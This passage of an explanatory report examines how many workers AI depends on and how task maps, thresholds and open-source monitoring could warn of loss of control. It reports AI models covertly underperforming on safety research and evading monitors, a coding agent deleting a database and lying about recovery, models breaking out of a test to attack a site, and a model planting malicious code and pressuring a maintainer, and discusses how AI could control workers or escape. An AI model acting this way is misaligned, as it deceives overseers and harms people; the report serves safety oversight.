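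The results also depend on where the researcher draws the boundaries. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 420,500 Americans worked in electric power generation, transmission and distribution in 2025. Burleigh cites a US Department of Energy figure of 8.5 million for the whole energy sector, about twenty times as many. Outsourcing causes a similar problem. If a chipmaker dismisses its network support staff and buys the service from a cloud company, its own headcount falls, but AI still depends on people to do that work.

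Growth can also hide automation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment in chips and components, electric power, and computing infrastructure to rise from about 1.28 million in 2025 to 1.49 million in 2035. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be able to manage without people by then. The projection isn't strong evidence against her, because the bureau looks for gradual changes in each occupation and would probably miss a breakthrough in robotics. Even if automation happens quickly, total employment could rise for years because companies are building so many data centres. Researchers should therefore also report how many people are needed for a fixed amount of AI computing.

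### Why the last one percent can take so many people

The formula counts hours of work, but people also have to be in the right place. Suppose 10,000 people maintain equipment for AI, and machines take over 99% of their work. The remaining 1% amounts to 100 full-time posts. But if the work is spread over 2,000 sites that each need someone at hand, 2,000 people are still needed, each with about two hours of work in a 40-hour week.

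| Arrangement | People needed |
|---|---|
| Count hours only | 100 |
| One person at each of 2,000 sites | 2,000 |
| One person on duty at each site day and night | 8,400 |

The last figure assumes 40-hour weeks, so covering all 168 hours of the week takes 4.2 people per site. In that case, automating 99% of the work would reduce the number of people by only 16%. But if the sites are close together and repairs can wait a day, one technician could look after twenty of them and 100 people would be enough. To make the count realistic, researchers would have to find out how many sites there are, how quickly someone must respond, and whether the same person can handle every fault.

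Shared facilities raise the number further. If AI uses 5% of a power station's electricity, the formula assigns it 5% of the staff. But an AI system that wanted to keep the station running for itself would need nearly all the staff, because a plant with one customer still needs operators and repairs.

An AI system could also need fewer workers than these. Today's workforce supports a large and growing AI industry, but a system that only had to keep running could run fewer copies on the chips it already had. The number of workers also depends on how long the system has to last. It would need electricity immediately, but it might manage for years without new chips, and longer still without the miners who supply the chip factories. To resist shutdown for a month, it could need only a tiny fraction of Cotra's tens of millions of workers. Researchers should count the workers needed for different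 periods separately, such as a day, a month and ten years.

### The suppliers that national data miss

A count based on American data would leave out the Taiwanese experts in Lee's example and the Chilean miners. The count might also fall because a factory moved abroad. Economists have tools for tracing work through supply chains, but none is detailed enough yet.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment and Total Requirements Matrix* estimates how many jobs a million dollars of an industry's output creates, directly and among its suppliers. Using it would count many workers that a simple headcount misses, but its tables cover only domestic employment. The bureau withdrew the tables in February 2026 because of errors in the underlying data and planned to publish corrected tables with its next projections.

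The OECD's *Trade in employment* database estimates how many of a country's jobs depend on demand from other countries. Its estimate for the US in 2020 was more than 11 million. An extension described in the OECD's *Measuring employment in global value chains by workforce characteristics* breaks such figures down by occupation for 43 countries, but it covers only 12 industries and ends in 2018. With so few industries, it can't separate chipmaking from other manufacturing. A researcher could use these data to check whether a global total was roughly plausible, but would have to collect figures from individual companies for the stages that matter most.

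Even an accurate world total could mislead, because some people are much harder to replace than others. A few hundred specialists at one of Globaia's chokepoints may matter more to AI's survival than a million construction workers. The map should list the people at each chokepoint separately and record how long it would take to train their replacements.

### Would needing people keep AI under control?

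If AI still needs the work of tens of millions of people, it probably can't kill everyone and keep operating. But people who do essential work don't necessarily have power over whoever depends on them. Governments need the work of millions of citizens and can still control them. AI could likewise control the people it needs, particularly if they relied on it so much that stopping work would also cut off their own electricity and food.

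AI also wouldn't have to persuade most of the workers it depends on to take its side. Power station staff already keep data centres running for ordinary wages, and they would probably continue if they didn't know that anything had changed. Humanity could resist by withholding this work only if the workers learned of the danger, agreed about it and could afford to stop.

A small number of essential workers would be easier to bribe or threaten than a large number. At $100,000 each, 2,000 people would cost $200 million a year, while 20 million would cost $2 trillion. A small group could also work in secret, which tens of millions of people could not. But each member of a small group has more power to stop the work, because there may be nobody to take over. If the 2,000 people in the maintenance example were all specialists, a few refusals could shut down important sites, whereas refusing would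 achieve very little if AI could guide any passer-by through the same repairs. The count should therefore separate specialists from workers whom AI could replace with anyone willing to follow instructions.

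## Using task maps for early warning

The number of people AI depends on could fall for years, and the share of AI research tasks that AI does alone could rise, without anyone deciding that either had reached a dangerous level. These figures work as warnings only if somebody decides in advance which values should cause alarm and who must do what in response.

### What a warning has to do

A useful warning comes far enough before the threshold to leave time to act, and is rarely false. These aims conflict because an alarm set at a lower level of ability sounds earlier but is also more likely to be false.

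False alarms are especially hard to avoid when the danger is rare. Suppose a government regularly checks whether AI is about to reach a dangerous level, and in one check out of ten it really is. The alarm sounds in 90% of those checks and in 20% of the others. In 100 checks, it would sound correctly 9 times and falsely 18 times, so two out of three alarms would be false.

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on the response they trigger. If the first response is a few weeks of extra testing, a company can tolerate two false alarms for each real one. If the response is to halt an expensive training run, its staff will soon look for reasons to ignore the alarm. It is probably better to start with cheap responses and move to more expensive ones as the evidence grows. False alarms are also hard to count afterwards, because when a company slows down after a warning and nothing bad happens,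 the warning may have been false or the slowdown may have prevented the harm.

### The thresholds developers have set

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a threshold for automated research and development. A company meets it if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research. The doubling refers to the pace of progress in AI's overall capabilities, not to researchers' productivity. For example, if a normal year brought a ninefold gain in effective computing power, a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

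Another of Anthropic's thresholds concerns misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue aims their developers didn't intend. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that permanently raises the odds of a global catastrophe.

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't release a model at the "High" level until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and at the "Critical" level it requires safeguards during development too. AI self-improvement is one of the tracked risks. Concealing abilities, self-replication and preventing shutdown are only "research" categories, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, adds three tiers for loss of control.

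| Tier | Ability to do complex work | Ability to escape notice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliable on multi-step tasks, but below expert humans | Deceives only in narrow cases, with heavy prompting |
| 2 | Broadly equal to an expert on long, complex tasks | Reliably evades many kinds of evaluation |
| 3 | Better than the top experts on most complex projects | Monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion |

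OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement. Google DeepMind revised its framework in September 2025 to cover misaligned models that might stop their operators from directing, modifying or shutting them down. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) describes this as a move from treating such behaviour as theoretical to writing concrete protocols against it.

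None of these thresholds uses an occupational task measure. Anthropic's comes closest because it names two occupations, but it doesn't list their tasks or specify how to test them. Version 2.1 of the policy, from March 2025, had a separate threshold for fully automating entry-level AI research work, which would have been reached earlier and been easier to check against a task list. In the current version, Anthropic acknowledges that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible. A task map could help define one.

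### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish frameworks for assessing catastrophic risks, including loss of control. The European Union's code of practice calls for them to evaluate and reduce such risks. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) argues that neither defines loss of control completely enough to guide consistent oversight.

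This leaves developers considerable freedom to decide what counts. OpenAI's legal framework, for instance, defines loss of control to include autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. That definition covers harm already done, and a warning would have to come earlier. The laws are also unlikely to correct weak thresholds by themselves because, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out, regulators based the laws partly on the developers' own frameworks.

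Carlucci and colleagues also looked for the people responsible for acting on a warning. In the public documents they studied, they found a named person or body with the authority to widen a system's deployment, but none with the authority to pause or restrict it. Companies may well have assigned that job privately. But outsiders can't estimate how long a response would take if they don't know who would order it.

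### How much warning the thresholds have given

In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its newest model didn't cross the version of its research threshold then in force, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. By August, the company's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The tests could no longer show how far away the threshold was.

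In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. On November 9, Anthropic published an assessment that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain. The next day, it stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the company based this statement on its rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on what current models had done.

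Anthropic rewrote the threshold during the nine months between the February and November statements. The two statements therefore concern somewhat different thresholds, so the nine months are not a clear measure of how much warning there was. The November decision was still forward-looking, as a warning should be.

Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* drew on extensive private data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the assessment's finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If the threshold is a doubling, that range extends both below and above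 it.

OpenAI's thresholds have caused similar trouble. After its models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face in July, experts disagreed over whether they had reached the Critical level for hacking. Fortune (2026) quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who thought OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked if this incident didn't cross it. The article also suggested that only a more serious kind of software flaw might count. In a separate announcement about newer test results, OpenAI wrote that it had concluded "last night" that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability. It had rated earlier models High, which gave the company an intermediate warning, but the public got very little notice of the last step.

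### Indications and Warning

After the Second World War, American intelligence analysts developed a method called Indications and Warning to anticipate missile launches and troop movements. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, propose using it to warn of loss of control over AI.

The method distinguishes an indicator, which is something to watch for, from an indication, which is evidence that it is happening. For example, "troops gather near the border" is an indicator, and a photograph of a new camp there is an indication. Analysts choose the indicators in advance so they don't have to decide during a crisis whether an event matters.

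Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose seven indicators:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing the wrong goals while seeming to behave
- manipulation of people, especially vulnerable users
- deception
- self-preservation, such as avoiding shutdown
- acquiring resources without permission
- goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that works in training but causes harm elsewhere
- drift, or a gradual loss of good behaviour after release

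Warning levels run from 0, when nobody has observed any of the seven indicator behaviours, to 5, when people's means of control have failed and harm is widespread. At level 1, researchers have seen the behaviours only in controlled settings. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and level 3 covers consistent patterns across different uses. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, concealment, measurable harm, or three or more indicators in one case.

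The levels need more precise rules. In one of the paper's examples, a coding agent wiped a company's database, created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. The paper connects this behaviour with deception, self-preservation and scheming. The incident belongs to level 2 because it is isolated, but it also shows three indicators, together with concealment and harm, which are signs of level 4. Two careful analysts could therefore report very different levels from the same event. The paper takes no position on the current level.

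They also acknowledge that loss of control may happen in ways nobody has foreseen, that dangerous systems may already be in wide use by level 4, and that AI can act faster than people can respond. These are reasons to use indicators that change before the behaviour becomes serious.

The US military's definition of an indicator, which the paper quotes, covers an adversary's intention *or capability*, but all seven of the proposed indicators concern behaviour. A task map could supply some indicators of capability, much as an intelligence agency counts a neighbour's tanks as well as recording its threats.

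### Watching from outside

Most records of what AI systems do belong to the companies that run them. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) asked how much outsiders could detect from open sources, meaning information anyone can lawfully obtain. They interviewed 14 specialists and listed 12 observable traces of AI operating outside human control.

They prioritise three methods. The first is to collect conversations users have shared publicly and look for deception or other worrying behaviour. The second is to use internet records to spot AI systems that make unexpected connections or copy themselves to new servers. The third is to compare what a system tells its operators with what it actually does.

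The second method includes monitoring traffic to the few cloud providers that run the most advanced models, which Bollinger and colleagues consider the most reliable place to look. An escaped agent that depended on such a model would have to keep contacting one of these providers. But they rate this monitoring as only moderately feasible, and outsiders could see much less of a system that ran entirely on its own computers.

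Bollinger and colleagues call open sources "complementary, not primary" because they can't detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence. Nobody has tested the methods on a real case either. The strength of open sources is their independence from developers, who can redact their own assessments but not other people's records.

Open sources may be better suited to detecting gradual over-reliance. Budgets, purchasing records and regulatory filings are fairly easy to get, and they can show that an institution is handing over more of its work to AI than it intended. Bollinger and colleagues rate the value of these sources for detection as medium. A task map would make them more useful by showing which tasks the institution has handed over and whether it still employs anyone who can do them.

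### Task data as indicators

The share of all O*NET tasks that AI can do would be a poor indicator of approaching loss of control, since AI could learn thousands of office tasks without coming any closer to escaping. The table lists possible narrower indicators. The indications in it are invented examples.

| Indicator | What would count as an indication | What it would warn of |
|---|---|---|
| AI completes a step that an escape requires | A system rents a server without help in 8 of 10 trials | Active loss of control |
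| AI finds a way around a step it can't do | A system hires and directs someone to replace a disk | Active loss of control |
| AI takes over AI research | AI completes 70% of listed research tasks alone | Faster progress in every other ability |
| People can no longer do the work themselves | Staff fail a drill with the AI switched off | Gradual over-reliance |
| AI depends on fewer people | A chip factory runs for a month without its specialists | Self-sufficient AI |

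Each entry should specify in advance the system, the tools, the success rate and the response. If a system succeeds in renting a server for the first time, the response might be to test the next step in the plan. After a failed drill, the firm might have to retrain its staff.

The research indicator is the closest to practical use. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic has published its own figures and plans to let outside evaluators monitor them from inside the company. Combined with a detailed task list, such figures could show which parts of the research still need people, as well as how much is automated.

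### How long a warning lasts

Even an accurate indicator may leave too little time. Suppose that a company tracks the share of AI research tasks that AI completes alone, and that this share rises by two percentage points a month. The company sets its alarm at 70% and believes that research will become dangerously fast at 90%. If *T* is the threshold, *L* the alarm level and *r* the monthly rise, the warning time is

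(*T* − *L*) / *r* = (90 − 70) / 2 = 10 months

The company then needs three months to confirm the figure with tests, one to analyse the results, and six to put safeguards in place. These steps also take ten months, so there is no margin for delay.

The company could also have set the threshold wrong. An error of ten points moves the date by five months. If research really becomes dangerously fast at 80%, the company will reach that point five months after the alarm, when it has been working on safeguards for only one month.

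| Change to the example | Warning time (months) | Time needed (months) | Margin (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| The true threshold is 80% | 5 | 10 | −5 |
| The share rises four points a month | 5 | 10 | −5 |
| The company measures every six months and has just missed 70% | 4 | 10 | −6 |
| The alarm is at 60% | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Work on safeguards starts at the alarm | 10 | 6 | 4 |

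An error of ten points would not be surprising, since nobody knows which research tasks matter most for speeding up progress. Anthropic had a similar problem with the first version of its policy, which called for a safety buffer between its tests and the dangerous level. The company later admitted that it couldn't confidently predict the buffer with its techniques. It also lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed work. That was reasonable, but the fourth row shows the possible downside of a longer interval.

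The third row may be the most worrying for AI research, because AI that can do more of the research can speed up its own progress. If AI begins to accelerate research at 70%, the share may rise faster than two points a month. It could also rise more slowly, since the last tasks may be the hardest. A straight-line forecast is therefore only a starting point, and the company should recalculate the date after every measurement.

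The last two rows show the available remedies. Lowering the alarm threshold to 60% would barely cover a ten-point error, and it would also cause more false alarms. Starting work on safeguards immediately saves four months, but some of that work will be wasted if the tests show that the alarm was false. Little is wasted on safeguards that would be useful anyway, such as better security and more thorough logs, so starting those early is clearly worthwhile.

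### Sudden jumps in ability

The calculation assumes steady progress, but AI improves in steps because companies release new models every few months. Suppose the share is now 68% and jumps 12 points every six months, which still averages two points a month. The next model takes it to 80%, which sets off the alarm, and the one after that takes it to 92%. The company would have six months' warning instead of ten.

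Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, raise a more basic objection. A test can prove that a system has an ability but not that it lacks one, and the milder abilities that evaluators watch for may not appear before the dangerous ones. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a set of common memory flaws in software. With better tools around it, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. A warning system that retested only new models would have missed this improvement.

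Part of the answer is to retest whenever the tools improve, and to give the system the best tools available. A task map also helps because it records the steps of a plan separately. Success on the whole plan can rise sharply while each step improves gradually, so someone watching the steps may see the jump coming. Progress on most written work also seems to be more gradual than sudden.

A task map can't give early warning if several of the abilities necessary for loss of control appear at once. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists sudden change as models grow larger among the limitations of its own assessment. The only protection against a sudden jump is a safeguard already in place, such as strict limits on what an untested model can access. A task map can help decide which safeguards to prepare, but a company that waits for the map to change before building any will sometimes be too late.

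### Models that hide what they can do

A model might also do badly on purpose. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 16% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as research on AI's capabilities, but about 10% when the work was presented as safety research. The company's monitors mostly failed to detect the behaviour.

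The drop was associated with Astra's ethical doubts about the work, and the finding doesn't prove that the model was hiding its abilities to avoid restrictions. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI didn't find the exact cause. The motive matters little for a warning system, because the recorded score was too low either way and nothing in the model's answers revealed this.

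An underestimate of this size could keep the alarm in the example from going off. If the model did only ten sixteenths as well as it could on every task behind the figure, a true share of 90% would appear as 56%, and the company would reach the threshold without ever measuring 70%. This shows how much the alarm depends on the model making an honest effort, though the case is extreme because it applies a gap from one set of tasks to all of them.

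OpenAI's method is also a good countermeasure. Evaluators can give a model the same work under different descriptions and treat any gap between the scores as a sign that the lower one is wrong. They can also compare a new model with its predecessor. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap, so older models' scores may provide a minimum that newer models should beat. Evaluators can also check records of ordinary use, because a model that fails a programming test but does similar programming for customers every day evidently has the ability.

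These checks work best for tasks with harmless equivalents. Barnett and Thiergart note that extra training can sometimes draw out a hidden ability, but only if people can supply examples of the task done well, which they can't do for methods no human has discovered. A map should therefore treat failures on dangerous steps as provisional.

### Conduct as well as ability

A warning based on ability alone can also miss how a system behaves. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with internet access and with its usual cyber safeguards off. According to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says that no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct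 "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*.

Much of this would look like ordinary competence on an occupational task map, because programmers submit code to shared projects and try to persuade maintainers to accept it. The map would show that the model could do both, but not that it would use these abilities against a stranger. Asking the model would not have settled this either. When asked separately, it often said that attacking would be harmful, but when the institute replayed the scenario and told it that the target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked no less often.

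It makes sense to use both records of conduct and task maps. Records like those that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues want to collect show how systems have behaved, and a task map shows how much damage they could do if they behaved that way elsewhere. Deception by a system that can't keep a server running calls for correction, but it calls for a much faster response if the system can rent servers, raise money and copy itself, even if the two incidents look alike.

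Data on what models can do also help companies avoid relying too much on good behaviour. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replayed scenario, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use. If models seem to behave better while the list of steps they can complete keeps growing, a company has no good reason to relax the safeguards that limit what they can access.
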